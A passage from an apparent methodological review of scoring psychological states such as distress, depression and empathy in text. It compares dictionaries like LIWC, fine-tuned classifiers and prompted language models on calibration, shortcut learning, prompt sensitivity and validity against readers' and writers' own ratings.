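A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 69% of texts that score 0.69 have a positive label. The threshold calculation above works only under this condition. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the predicted label, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are correct:

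ECE = sum over bins of (texts in bin / all texts) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident about each of 60 texts and gets 75% of them right, and is 60% confident about each of another 40 and gets 60% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0. Weighting each gap by its share of the texts gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

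Pall and Yadav's models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.06 on posts from their own collection and about 0.5 on Twitter posts. BERT classified 46% of the tweets correctly, with an ECE of 0.51. If nearly all of that calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was around 97%.

A simple repair is temperature scaling, which divides the total inside the formula by a constant T before computing the probability. With T = 2, the total of 0.8 becomes 0.4 and the probability falls from 0.69 to 0.60. Pall and Yadav chose T using a tenth of each new platform's texts, which cut the calibration error by 88%. The AUC barely changed, since the scaling leaves the ranking of texts almost unchanged. The AUC was the bigger problem, having fallen from 0.98 to about 0.60 on Twitter. Further fine-tuning on the same few hundred labelled texts raised the AUC by 0.22 on average across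 platforms. Part of the original drop may come from the labels, because the new platforms had only emotion labels, which Pall and Yadav had to convert, for instance by counting anger as stress.

A change in the base rate also makes a classifier poorly calibrated. Suppose half of the training texts were positive, but only one in a thousand is positive in the service that uses the classifier. If the positive and negative texts each resemble those in the training data, the odds that a given text is positive fall by a factor of about 1,000. A text with p = 0.69 has odds of 2.2 to 1, which become 0.0022 to 1. The correct probability is then about 0.2%, but the classifier will still output 0.69 until someone corrects b.

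A classifier's probabilities can be well calibrated for something other than the psychological state of interest. Boulila and colleagues achieved an ECE of 0.003, which is close to perfect, but their labels recorded which Reddit forum a post came from. When their model gives a post 69%, that is a very good estimate of the chance that the post came from the depression forum, but the chance that its writer is depressed could be quite different.

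### Learning the topic, the source or the author

During training, a model can learn any pattern that reduces the loss. Shortcut learning means relying on rules that work on the test data but fail when conditions change. In a forum dataset, the topic is an obvious shortcut, since people in a depression forum discuss antidepressants whether they feel terrible or much better. The source forum is another, because each forum has its own slang, rules and typical post length.

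Even a rare shortcut can make a classifier fail. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added actors' names to film reviews so that each name appeared with either praise or criticism. Although only 1% of the training reviews contained these names, the classifier got every review wrong when an actor associated with praise appeared in a negative review, or the reverse. By analogy, a medication name or a moderator's standard greeting might mislead a classifier trained on mental health data, even if few of the texts contain it.

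A classifier can also use an author's identity as a shortcut. If one depressed person wrote forty posts and some are in the training set, the classifier can score the rest by recognising that person's habits, perhaps a favourite phrase or emoji. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) demonstrates something similar for recorded speech. It varied how many speakers appeared in both the training and test sets while keeping the training set the same size, and found that models which classified depression well also retained strong information about who was speaking. Boulila and colleagues could not check whether their Reddit training and test sets shared authors, so their classifiers may still have used this shortcut despite the careful split.

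The main defence is to split the data by the suspected shortcut, so that all texts from one author, source or topic are in either the training set or the test set. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, adds a simple check, which is to train a model on information that should not be sufficient, such as the metadata alone. If that model does well, the dataset is flawed. For distress, one could train a classifier on only posting time and message length and see how well it performs.

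### Prompted language models

A prompted language model receives the text and written instructions. *An AI-Powered Research Assistant in the Lab* (Carmona-Díaz, Jiménez-Leal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that instructions cover the project's context, the coder's role, the task and the expected output. A prompt for distress might define the construct, explain that distress about a fictional character doesn't count, give a scale from 0 to 3 and request a single digit. Researchers can also add labelled examples, and Feuerriegel and colleagues say a few dozen are typically enough. Neither the instructions nor the examples change the model's internal numbers.

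A researcher can turn a prompted language model's answer into a score in more than one way. The model produces a probability for each possible next token. If the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 get probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, taking the most likely digit gives a rating of 2, and averaging the digits by their probabilities gives 1.7. The average retains more information, but it requires the probabilities, which some commercial services don't disclose.

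These choices greatly affect the scores. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) combined 11 open models with different wordings, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters", and applied each to the same 189 interviews. The criterion was the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression questionnaire on which 10 points or more counts as a positive screen. No interviewee got the same verdict from all 880 raters. The choice of model explained 30% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%.

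Some of the disagreement was about how many people to flag. One pair of models ranked people about equally well (AUC of 0.81 and 0.80), but in their typical set-ups the first would flag 24 people in 100 and the second 80. Lin also made every rater flag the same number of people, to separate disagreement about how many to flag from disagreement about which ones. The table gives the median share of decisions that changed when one choice changed.

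| Choice that changed | Cutoff of 10 | Equal numbers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | 35% | 25% |
| One overall rating, where the other version sums eight symptoms | 24% | 15% |
| Instruction to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Answer letters in reverse order | 20% | 21% |
| Instruction to answer as a psychiatrist | 7% | 8% |

Reversing the letters changed a fifth of the decisions. This is the most worrying result, because whether "A" stands for "not at all" or "nearly every day" has no clinical meaning. Rating unmentioned symptoms as absent is a real change of policy, so one would expect it to affect the results. Digits worked better than letters.

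The models included Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Larger models ranked people better but were no better calibrated. Resetting each rater's cutoff took only 40 labelled participants and raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. It also cut disagreement between raters from 40% to 20%, so one person in five would still get a different decision from a different rater.

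Prompt wording affects results on other tasks too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that rearranging the clauses of a prompt shifted its results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms made little difference. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) classes such effects as failures of parallel-forms reliability, the requirement that two equivalent versions of a test give the same result. On this view, each prompt is one version of the test, so a researcher who reports only one prompt has not shown whether equivalent prompts would give the same result. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) suggests checking for this with 20 prompts per dataset that share a meaning but differ in style.

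The same prompt can give different results when a provider updates the model or when the same model runs on different software. When Lin ran a compressed copy of Qwen2.5 7B with another program, a median of 21% of its decisions changed.

Asking the model how sure it is hasn't helped much so far. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) tested eight models, which rated texts for 14 constructs and stated the probability that each rating was within a set distance of the human one. GPT-5-mini's ratings had the highest correlation with human ratings, but its calibration error was 0.47. A case study estimated how strongly inflation was related to the tone of US central bank minutes. The coefficient was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with GPT-5-nano's labels. Keeping only the sentences with a stated confidence above 90 made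 the estimate worse, lowering it to 0.026.

### Developing a prompt without fooling oneself

Researchers normally write a prompt, compare its output with human labels, look at the disagreements and revise. This is sensible, but each revision fits the prompt more closely to those texts. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on 500 texts, and each prompt would label 80% of texts correctly in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 83% by luck. Similar prompts make similar errors, so the gain from luck is probably smaller, but the best prompt's reported accuracy will still be too high.

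Bunt, Goddard and colleagues (2025), in *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification*, guarded against this by dividing their data. They used GPT-4o for three tasks: finding reported speech in online diaries, finding places in Reddit dialogues where one person prompts another to clarify, and classifying the harm reported in complaints to British hospitals. Each task had 1,500 texts with human labels. They developed their prompts on 500 of these, then fixed the wording and tested it once on the other 1,000.

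During development they also checked whether the prompt covered the whole concept, and used the model's responses to refine their own definitions. A disagreement between the model and the human coders sometimes shows that the coding rules were vague. Researchers can then legitimately revise the rules, as long as the coders apply the new ones to the test texts without seeing the model's answers. Otherwise the human codes shift towards the model's answers, and agreement rises even if the model measures the concept no better.

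### Context, negation and the construct

BERT and current language models are transformers, networks that update each word's vector several times by mixing in the vectors of other words. In "I am not sad anymore", the vector for "sad" takes in information from "not", so it differs from the one in "I am sad". Different words tend to follow the two sentences, so this difference helps with prediction and training preserves it.

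Lin's reversed statement shows that having this information in a vector is not enough. Cosine similarity combines the few dimensions that reflect negation with hundreds that reflect the topic, so the topic mostly determines the score. A fine-tuned classifier can learn to give negation more weight, and a prompted model can apply an instruction to rate only present feelings. Either could give "I am not sad anymore, I just miss my old job" a low score for current sadness, whereas the dictionary count gave it 9.1%.

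That would be a correct interpretation of the sentence. But the student who wrote "lol i'm fine" also denied feeling bad, and a model that interprets denials literally will give that message a low score too. A model that treats "so done with everything" as a warning will classify this student correctly but misclassify many others who type the same words after a dull week. The message doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

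A model's agreement with a depression score can also be misleadingly high when the text it reads contains the answers that make up the score. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, prompted models to estimate the depression scores of 110 people from two interviews with each person, one diagnostic and one about their life history. The criterion was the score from the diagnostic interview. Estimates from that interview matched it almost perfectly, while estimates from the life history matched it less closely. But both sets of estimates correlated about equally, at roughly 0.54, with a separate questionnaire that participants filled in themselves. The diagnostic interview had seemed better because it overlapped with the criterion. The researchers recommend treating such near-perfect results as evidence of reliability,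 much like agreement with a second rater.

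## Validity: agreement with readers and with writers

Most studies that compare dictionaries with learned classifiers use readers' labels as the criterion, and the classifiers usually match those labels much better. Fewer studies compare scores with writers' self-reports. Even the best classifiers tend to do worse on that criterion, and in a study of everyday texts by Dutch speakers, a traditional tool outperformed three language models.

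### Tweets, earnings calls and financial news

*From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, an article in *Information Systems Research*, compares four families of methods on three tasks. The first was to find resilience in governors' tweets, meaning language about adapting to change or recovering from hardship. The second was to find empathy in single sentences from calls in which executives discuss company earnings. The third was to tell positive from negative phrases in financial news and press releases. Trained annotators had labelled all the texts. The table gives the AUC for each method.

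| Method | Resilience | Empathy | Financial polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Small neural network trained from scratch | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned BERT or a close relative | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.95 | 0.94 | over 0.9999 |

In all three tasks the construct is a property of the text, so readers are suitable judges of it. Their labels don't indicate how the writer felt, because a governor who feels defeated can still post a resilient tweet.

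Some of the dictionaries were odd choices, but a badly chosen list can't explain the whole gap. One of the two empathy dictionaries added up LIWC's categories for feelings, death, money, work and confidence, although executives on an earnings call talk about money and work whether or not they show empathy. The other, which its developers derived from a trained model, scored almost the same (0.67 against 0.66).

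The test texts were probably easier than ordinary ones. According to the appendices of *From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, two annotators rated 3,299 sentences for empathy, and the researchers discarded the 544 on which the annotators disagreed. They also discarded all neutral financial phrases, leaving 1,967 of about 5,000, because the dictionary had only positive and negative words. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) finds that language models reproduce readers' emotion labels but not readers' uncertainty about them, a weakness that a test without disputed texts cannot reveal.

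Only 12 of the 727 test sentences for empathy were empathetic. If one of the 12 fell from the top of a model's ranking to the middle, the AUC would drop by 0.5/12, or about 0.04, which is twice the difference between GPT-4o and the best fine-tuned model. GPT-4o's lead over the dictionaries is much too large to be explained by the rank of one sentence. Despite its high AUC, GPT-4o had low precision. At the cutoff with the best F1, only 4 of the 14 sentences it flagged were empathetic, and it missed the other 8 empathetic sentences.

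The fine-tuned row in the table shows the best of eight pretrained models for each task, and the best model was different each time. Some of the others did very badly, including RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, which scored only 0.64 on resilience and 0.59 on financial polarity, well below the dictionaries. The researchers also tried five prompting strategies for GPT-4o and reported the best one for each task. Because they chose the best models and prompts using the same scores they report, the scores in both rows are somewhat inflated. A team that fine-tuned one model and tested it once could have got a lower score than with a dictionary.

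The article also tests whether each method works equally well on typical and unusual texts, which matters if, for example, people in distress write in unusual ways. The researchers embedded every text, measured its cosine similarity to the average embedding, and split the texts into quarters from most unusual to most typical. They then calculated each method's AUC in each quarter and divided the standard deviation of the four values by their mean. A result of 0 means the method's AUC was the same in every quarter.

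GPT-4o was the steadiest, at 0.03 for resilience and empathy and below 0.01 for polarity. The fine-tuned models were at 0.09 for resilience, 0.07 for empathy and below 0.01 for polarity. The resilience dictionary, at 0.08, was about as steady as the fine-tuned model but much less accurate. The empathy dictionaries varied more, at 0.27 and 0.29, as did the polarity dictionary, at 0.12. The empathy figures are weak evidence because there were only 12 empathetic sentences, an average of three per quarter.

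### Who the readers are

The labels depend on who reads the texts. The same researchers had 571 people with minimal training label 12 texts each, and their answers matched the trained annotators' labels 66% of the time. People who reported better cognitive function matched more often on resilience and empathy. People who rated their own emotional intelligence higher matched more often on financial polarity but less often on empathy, where each extra point on the seven-point self-rating scale lowered the odds of a match by about 33%.

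The words that participants highlighted as influencing them suggest an explanation. Those who rated their emotional intelligence highly often counted apologies and thanks as empathy. The trained annotators used a narrower definition, which was attention to other people's needs, perspectives and welfare. The article treats the trained annotators as correct, which is reasonable given that definition. But the readers who responded to an apology may be better judges of whether an upset person would find a reply empathetic.

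These differences carry over to classifiers, so a classifier's apparent validity depends partly on who provided the labels. A model fine-tuned on empathy labels from participants above the median on both abilities reached an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.66 for labels from participants below the median and 0.81 for labels from the trained annotators.

Instructing GPT-4o to act as a coder with superior cognitive abilities raised its AUC for resilience from 0.949 to 0.954, a much smaller effect than the choice of human labellers had.

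### Other comparisons with readers

Dictionaries also trail learned methods in most other studies, but the best learned method varies between studies. Macanovic and Przepiorka (2024), in *A systematic evaluation of text mining methods for short texts*, used online posts that trained coders had labelled for motives, norms, emotions and stances. Language models trained on the coders' labels did best in all four tasks. GPT-4, given short instructions but no such training, did less well. Dictionaries were good at finding rare categories but produced too many false positives. In some cases simpler methods came close to the best models, so training a large model would have brought little improvement.

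GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may well outperform the trained classifiers. Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, already found GPT accurate in 12 languages without additional training, again judged against human annotations.

Agreement with readers also depends on what the readers are judging. In *HEART-felt Narratives* (2024), the rank correlation between GPT-4 and expert readers of the same personal stories was 0.80 for a character's vulnerability but only about 0.46 for shifts in emotion. The much smaller Llama 3 8B did slightly better on shifts in emotion, at 0.52.

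Combining dictionaries can work better than using a single one. Van der Veen and Bleich (2024), in *A python-based method for automated textual sentiment analysis*, averaged the scores from several general-purpose dictionaries and report strong results compared with machine learning and language models. Averaging presumably helps because the dictionaries make different mistakes. If only one of them wrongly counts "sick" as negative, the error has less effect on the average. They applied the method to press coverage to measure the tone of articles, not the feelings of their writers.

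*Detecting spiritual pain in electronic medical records using large language models* tested contemporary language models on nurses' records. The models performed about as well as classical language processing had in an earlier study of terminally ill cancer patients, where recall was 0.82 and precision 0.28. This comparison is rough because the studies are separate. Even a model that interpreted the notes perfectly would recover only what the nurses noticed and chose to record.

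### Same words, different scoring rule

These comparisons do little to explain why dictionaries perform worse, because the methods differ in their words, their training data and how they calculate scores all at once. Deng and Li used the same anchor words in a dictionary and a projection method to score posts on Keep, the Chinese fitness app. The dictionary score was the number of positive anchors minus negative ones, divided by one more than the total number of matches. Three scholars rated 518 posts for how specific the writer's goals were and 536 posts for bodily or emotional condition.

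| | Goal specificity | Bodily or emotional condition |
|---|---|---|
| Posts containing an anchor word | 32.4% | 9.7% |
| Dictionary's rank correlation with raters | 0.733 | 0.161 |
| Highest possible rank correlation at that coverage | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Projection's rank correlation with raters | 0.895 | 0.850 |

The third row is a calculation that the paper does not include. Every post without an anchor word gets a dictionary score of zero, so the dictionary cannot rank those posts against one another. If u is the share of such posts and the raters' scores contain no ties, then

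highest rank correlation = √(1 − u³)

For goal specificity, u is 0.676 and the maximum is about 0.83. The dictionary's 0.733 is not far below that, so its main problem was missing words. For bodily or emotional condition, u is 0.903 and the maximum is about 0.51. The dictionary reached less than a third of that, so even the posts it matched must have been in roughly the wrong order. (This assumes that the correlations include the unmatched posts. A correlation of 0.161 would not be statistically significant with only the 52 matched posts, and Deng and Li report that it is.)

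Projection scores every post, and it can use the words around an anchor to correct a misleading match. Both advantages depend on good vectors. Deng and Li trained theirs on 816 megabytes of text from the fitness community, so the program had plenty of data on how Keep's users write. Vectors trained on newspapers might do less well. The raters were told to code what a post stated without inferring broader motives, so this is another test of what a text expresses.

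### Survey answers about healthcare

*From Lexicons to Large Language Models* also tests the methods against the writers' own survey answers. The data come from a collection that Abbasi, Dobolyi and Netemeyer (2020) describe in *Constructing a Testbed for Psychometric Natural Language Processing*. More than 8,500 people answered survey questions on four healthcare topics. Directly below the questions on each topic, they answered an open question in a few sentences. A person's score is the average of their survey answers, and the classifier has to predict from the sentences alone whether that score is high or low.

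| Construct | What the survey measured | What the open question asked for | LIWC with trained weights | Fine-tuned BERT | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in doctors | Agreement with statements about one's doctor | Reasons for trusting or distrusting the doctor | 0.669 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| Health literacy | Difficulty with medical information | How able the person feels to understand it | 0.672 | 0.799 | 0.788 |
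| Health numeracy | Correct answers to number problems | An experience that showed health knowledge | 0.702 | 0.769 | 0.757 |
| Anxiety about seeing a doctor | Strength of anxious feelings during an examination | What makes the person most anxious | 0.667 | 0.729 | 0.717 |

(Numeracy is a test result, so only the other three are self-reports.)

For anxiety, BERT's lead over LIWC is 0.06, whereas the fine-tuned models led the dictionaries by 0.25 to 0.28 in the three tasks with readers' labels. The appendices suggest that the lead is smaller here because the researchers trained a classifier on LIWC's measures, not because dictionaries agree better with writers than with readers. Ordinary dictionary scores, including LIWC's anxiety category and a separate anxiety dictionary, did not exceed an AUC of 0.55 on any of the four constructs. The researchers then fed more than 90 LIWC measures into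 XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and trained it on 80% of the labelled answers.

The 0.667 comes from a learned classifier that takes word counts as its input. Compared with ordinary dictionary scores, BERT scores at least 0.18 higher for anxiety and at least 0.30 higher for trust, which is similar to its lead on readers' labels. Most of the narrowing comes from training the dictionary method. The researchers did not train the dictionaries in the other three tasks, and it would be useful to know how much of the gap would have remained if they had.

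The gap also narrows because the learned models do worse. The best of them scored at least 0.94 on each of the three reader-labelled tasks but between 0.73 and 0.85 here, probably because the texts don't contain enough information. If one person dreads every appointment and another feels slightly tense, both might write that they worry about bad test results. Both would have answered the open question properly, but their answers wouldn't show which of them is more anxious.

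The results for the four constructs fit this explanation. AUC is highest for trust, where the question practically asks people to state their score and give reasons, and lowest for anxiety, where the question asks for a cause rather than a degree. Abbasi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with an older classifier that distinguished the top quarter of scores from the bottom quarter. It was right 73% of the time for anxiety and about 80% for the other three. With only four constructs, the pattern could still be a coincidence.

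A chat message such as the student's "lol i'm fine" would probably be harder to score than these answers, because the student hasn't just been given a list of emotions. The participants had just read a list of anxious feelings and rated themselves on each, which may have influenced what they wrote and how they worded it. This is a milder form of the problem with the diagnostic interviews, where the text contained the answers that made up the criterion.

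GPT-4o came within about 0.01 of BERT on all four constructs. BERT had trained on thousands of answers paired with survey scores, while GPT-4o's prompt for anxiety had a task definition and two worked examples. If the answers had contained many signs of anxiety that an ordinary careful reader would miss, training on the survey scores should have given BERT a bigger lead.

### Traits and general well-being

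Older studies of self-reports mostly concern lasting traits. Eichstaedt and colleagues compared five methods on the posts of 65,896 Facebook users who had also completed surveys. Three were dictionary programs (LIWC, the General Inquirer and DICTION), and the other two were data-driven methods that found patterns in the posts' own vocabulary. The language associated with gender, age and personality was fairly consistent across the methods. LIWC2015 gave the strongest results of the dictionary programs, while the data-driven methods revealed more specific patterns and handled ambiguous words better. The researchers recommend using dictionaries and data-driven methods together.

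These Facebook results are only indirect evidence about psychological states, because pooled posts mostly reflect lasting dispositions. A method could predict anxious temperament well but fail to distinguish a person's bad evenings from their good ones.

Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022), in *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, report much closer agreement. They analysed people's written responses with transformers and found that the results agreed with standard well-being rating scales almost as closely as the scales' reliability allows. So text can come very close to self-report under good conditions, but these responses were an alternative format for the assessment itself, which is very different from inferring well-being from messages about something else.

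*Can an Algorithm Tell How Spiritual You Are?* (2025) is unusual in checking the same scores against both readers and writers. In one study, 2,199 American undergraduates wrote 6,597 short texts about their goals and completed questionnaires on spirituality, religiousness and mental health. In another, 357 adults wrote 714 essays, kept daily diaries for five weeks and completed behavioural measures of spirituality. Trained research assistants and GPT models rated the texts. The two sets of ratings agreed closely and were related just as strongly to the questionnaires and other measures.

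This is good evidence that a GPT model can replace a trained reader for this purpose, even with a construct as hard to define as spirituality. But the associations can be equal without being strong. If a writer's goals reveal only part of their spirituality, the research assistants and the model will both miss the rest. Spirituality is also fairly stable, so the result may not extend to moods.

### Feelings at the time of writing

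The evidence most relevant to psychological states comes from people who write and rate their feelings at about the same time. Kandala and Hoemann (2025), in *LLMs vs. Traditional Sentiment Tools in Psychology*, analysed about 25,000 texts from 102 Dutch speakers in Belgium. Participants answered the question "What is happening right now and how do you feel about it?" (quoted in an earlier version of the paper, *Are Lexicon-Based Tools Still the Gold Standard for Valence Analysis*) and rated how pleasant they felt on a scale from −50 to +50.

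Kandala and Hoemann tried to predict these ratings with LIWC, with Pattern, another dictionary-based tool, and with three language models adapted to Dutch (ChocoLlama-8B-Instruct, Reynaerde-7B-chat and GEITje-7B-ultra). Pattern did best, and the language models did worse than both dictionary tools. This is an exception to the usual result, and the setting is closer to the intended use than earnings calls are, because the texts were spontaneous and the writers were asked directly about feelings and supplied the ratings themselves.

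Still, the result is evidence against those three models more than against language models in general. They have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and models of that size also did unevenly on the reader-labelled tasks. In the resilience task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.80 against GPT-4o's 0.95. Flemish, the variety of Dutch spoken in Belgium, may have been harder for models trained on little of it. A small model may also interpret a text fairly well but be bad at converting that interpretation into a number between −50 and +50. A leading model of late 2026 might well beat Pattern on the same texts, but that would need testing.

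With about 245 texts per person, researchers can also use data like these to test why a tool predicts the ratings, which most studies cannot do. A tool might predict them because cheerful people write cheerful texts, or because each person's texts change with their mood. It measures states only in the second case. To separate the two, researchers can subtract each person's average rating from their ratings, and their average text score from their text scores, before correlating them. For a tool that detects only stable differences between people, the correlation would then be near zero.

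Averaging can make a text measure look far more accurate than it is for individuals. *Using ChatGPT for human–computer interaction research* compared ChatGPT's sentiment scores for questionnaire comments about augmented-reality interfaces with participants' average ratings of those interfaces, and found a correlation above 0.99. When many people comment on the same interface, their individual quirks of wording largely cancel out, so this correlation doesn't show that ChatGPT's scores would match each participant's satisfaction as closely.

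The size of this effect follows from a standard formula. If a share s of the variation in single scores reflects real differences between interfaces, and the rest is independent noise, then

reliability of an average of n scores = n × s / (1 + (n − 1) × s)

If s is only 0.10, the average of 100 comments has a reliability of 0.92, and the average of 1,000 has a reliability of 0.99. A tool that is nearly useless for one comment can therefore rank interfaces almost perfectly. The same applies to a dictionary, as long as its errors don't differ systematically between interfaces.

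### Are learned models simply more valid?

A safety team could conclude that a learned model's score is a more valid measure of a user's state than a dictionary's if learned models agree better with readers, readers can tell what state a writer is in, the published tests gave dictionaries a fair chance, and the advantage will carry over to the team's own messages.

The claim that good learned models agree with readers more closely than word lists do is well supported. It holds across several constructs and kinds of text, and most of the margins are too large to be due to chance or favourable test conditions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models probably do better still. But RoBERTa-large did worse than a word list on two tasks, so a team has to test the particular classifier it plans to use.

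Whether readers can tell what state a writer is in is much more doubtful. Bagdon and colleagues' readers often disagreed with the authors, and taking a majority vote barely helped. The cost of relying on readers is easy to work out in a simple case. If a model's score is related to the writer's feelings only through what readers perceive, then

r(model, writer) = r(model, reader) × r(reader, writer)

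Suppose readers' judgements correlate at 0.5 with writers' feelings. A dictionary that correlates at 0.4 with readers would then correlate at 0.20 with writers, and a language model that correlates at 0.8 with readers would correlate at 0.40 with writers. The model's correlation is still twice the dictionary's, but the difference between them falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A model that matched readers perfectly would correlate with writers at only 0.5.

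A method could escape that limit by using signs that readers miss. Pronoun counts might do this, if people really can't monitor their own pronouns, and so might a classifier trained directly on self-reports. BERT was trained that way in the healthcare comparison and barely beat GPT-4o, which is not very encouraging. But people who answer a direct question have less to hide than the student does, and such signs might matter more when the writer is keeping something back.

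Most comparisons aren't entirely fair to dictionaries either, because they put an untrained word count against a model trained on hundreds or thousands of labels, or against a language model trained on a vast amount of text. Training the weights raised LIWC's score from 0.55 or less to between 0.67 and 0.70 in the healthcare data, and averaging several dictionaries seems to help too. BERT still scored 0.06 to 0.18 higher than the trained version of LIWC when both were trained on the same answers. Fairer tests would probably shrink the advantage of learned models without removing it. Short texts also put dictionaries at a disadvantage, but tests on short texts are still fair for a team that scores chat messages, because its own texts are short.

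The assumption that the advantage will carry over to other settings has the least support. Pattern's success in Flemish shows that the ranking can reverse, but that study used a different language variety, a different criterion and smaller models, and it doesn't show which of these was responsible. A dictionary might still be good enough for a team that wants to know whether users are in a worse mood this month than last, because the team could average thousands of scores. A decision about one user depends on a single score, and the methods differ most and are all least valid at that level.

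Researchers can also ask people directly about their psychological states. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) concludes that questionnaires and structured interviews are still more reliable than language-model measures, whose accuracy depends heavily on the model and the prompt. A user who says "i'm fine" to a friend might or might not answer a direct question differently.

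Kandala and Hoemann's texts would suit a better comparison because they already include the writers' own ratings from the moment of writing. Researchers could add labels from several readers and scores from a trained dictionary, a fine-tuned classifier and a current language model. If the language model matched the readers but neither came close to the writers' ratings, a better model would be unlikely to help, and researchers would need longer texts or better questions.

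## What a readable score explains

A team that accepts the evidence for learned models may still prefer a dictionary, because anyone can read it. People call such a measure interpretable, which can mean three different things: that a person can read the rule that turns any text into a score, that a person can explain why a particular text got its score, or that the score means what its label says, so that a high sadness score indicates sadness.

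A plain word count fully supports claims about the rule that produced a score and the reason a text received it. "I am not sad anymore, I just miss my old job" scores 9.1% for negative emotion because one of its 11 words is "sad", which anyone can check in a few seconds. The label is still wrong for this sentence, and it can be wrong for a whole dataset, since a few frequent words often supply most of a category's matches.

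Dictionary scores can also easily lose their readability when they become inputs to another program. The 90-odd LIWC measures given to XGBoost in the healthcare comparison all had plain names, but nobody could work out one of its predictions by hand. The names don't show how XGBoost used the measures, either. A classifier might treat health words as a sign of which question a person was answering, so the category would improve predictions for a reason unrelated to its name.

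### Replacing LIWC scores with substitutes

*Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (Yeh, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the named categories are responsible when LIWC scores improve a depression classifier. One of the researchers, Ryan Boyd, helped develop LIWC-22. The team added LIWC scores to two base models and measured the change in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for people with and without depression. The first base model combined embeddings of each person's speech and transcript. The second used WhiSPA, a speech model trained to reflect meaning and psychological content.

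| Corpus | Language and setting | People (with depression) | Criterion | Change over first base | Change over WhiSPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | English, virtual interviewer | 189 (56) | PHQ-8 questionnaire | +0.012 | −0.021 |
| E-DAIC | English, virtual interviewer | 275 (66) | PHQ-8 questionnaire | +0.006 | +0.026 |
| EATD | Chinese, speaking tasks | 162 (30) | Self-rating scale | −0.008 | −0.024 |
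| MODMA | Chinese, clinical recordings | 52 (23) | Diagnosis | −0.003 | −0.005 |
| PDCH | Chinese, psychiatric consultations | 99 (85) | Hamilton depression scale | +0.004 | −0.014 |

The average change was +0.002 over the first base and −0.008 over WhiSPA. Both are tiny, and the direction varies between corpora.

The researchers then replaced the real LIWC scores with three substitutes. Rotated scores mix the categories into new columns that together hold nearly the same information, but no column matches a named category. Shuffled scores give each person someone else's real LIWC profile. Random scores are drawn separately for each category from the values in the training data, so even the combinations of scores are unrealistic. If real scores do no better than shuffled ones, the classifier gains nothing from what LIWC measured about each individual.

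| Real LIWC scores compared with | First base | WhiSPA |
|---|---|---|
| No LIWC scores | +0.002 | −0.008 |
| Rotated scores | +0.009 | +0.024 |
| Shuffled scores | +0.008 | −0.001 |
| Random scores | +0.006 | −0.003 |

None of these eight planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The largest difference, 0.024 over rotated scores, came mostly from DAIC-WOZ, where the difference was 0.084. It may also come from data processing, because a linear classifier with the usual penalty on large weights should make the same predictions from rotated columns as from the originals unless some step rescales the columns afterwards. Yeh and colleagues warn against treating the difference as support for the category names.

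The lack of significance means little by itself, because five corpora could not have produced a significant result. The researchers reduced each comparison to one number per corpus, since repeated tests on the same people aren't independent evidence. They then calculated how often differences this large would occur if each corpus were equally likely to favour either side. Five corpora allow 2⁵, or 32, combinations of signs. Even if LIWC helped in all five, the all-positive and all-negative combinations would be equally extreme, so p could not fall below 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. For just one of the eight comparisons to survive the correction, its p would have to be 0.00625 or less, which takes at least nine corpora.

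The sizes of the differences are more informative. As a check on the method, Yeh and colleagues shuffled the transcript embeddings in the same way. Real embeddings beat shuffled ones by 0.082, which wasn't significant either but was about ten times the corresponding figure for LIWC over the first base. The procedure can therefore produce a much larger difference when a feature set contributes more.

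One possible explanation is that the embeddings already contain what LIWC counts. But when the researchers tried to predict people's category scores from the base models, the predictions were on average worse than guessing the mean in every corpus. They used a simple linear method on few participants, so the explanation may still be right. The base models also had plenty of room to improve. With transcript embeddings alone, the average macro-F1 across eight classifiers ranged from 0.46 to 0.64 depending on the corpus, while labeling everyone in DAIC-WOZ healthy would give 0.41.

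Yeh and colleagues still recommend LIWC for describing a collection of texts. In both English corpora, people with depression used more words about negative emotion, the body and death. The Chinese corpora showed less consistent patterns, and the dictionary recognised fewer of their words. First-person pronouns and other signs of self-focus showed no stable difference, perhaps because an interviewer's questions limit how much people talk about themselves. Yeh and colleagues also value LIWC as a baseline that always gives the same text the same score and can be inspected. They limit their conclusions to classifiers that use fixed embeddings averaged over each participant, so fine-tuned models might give a different result.

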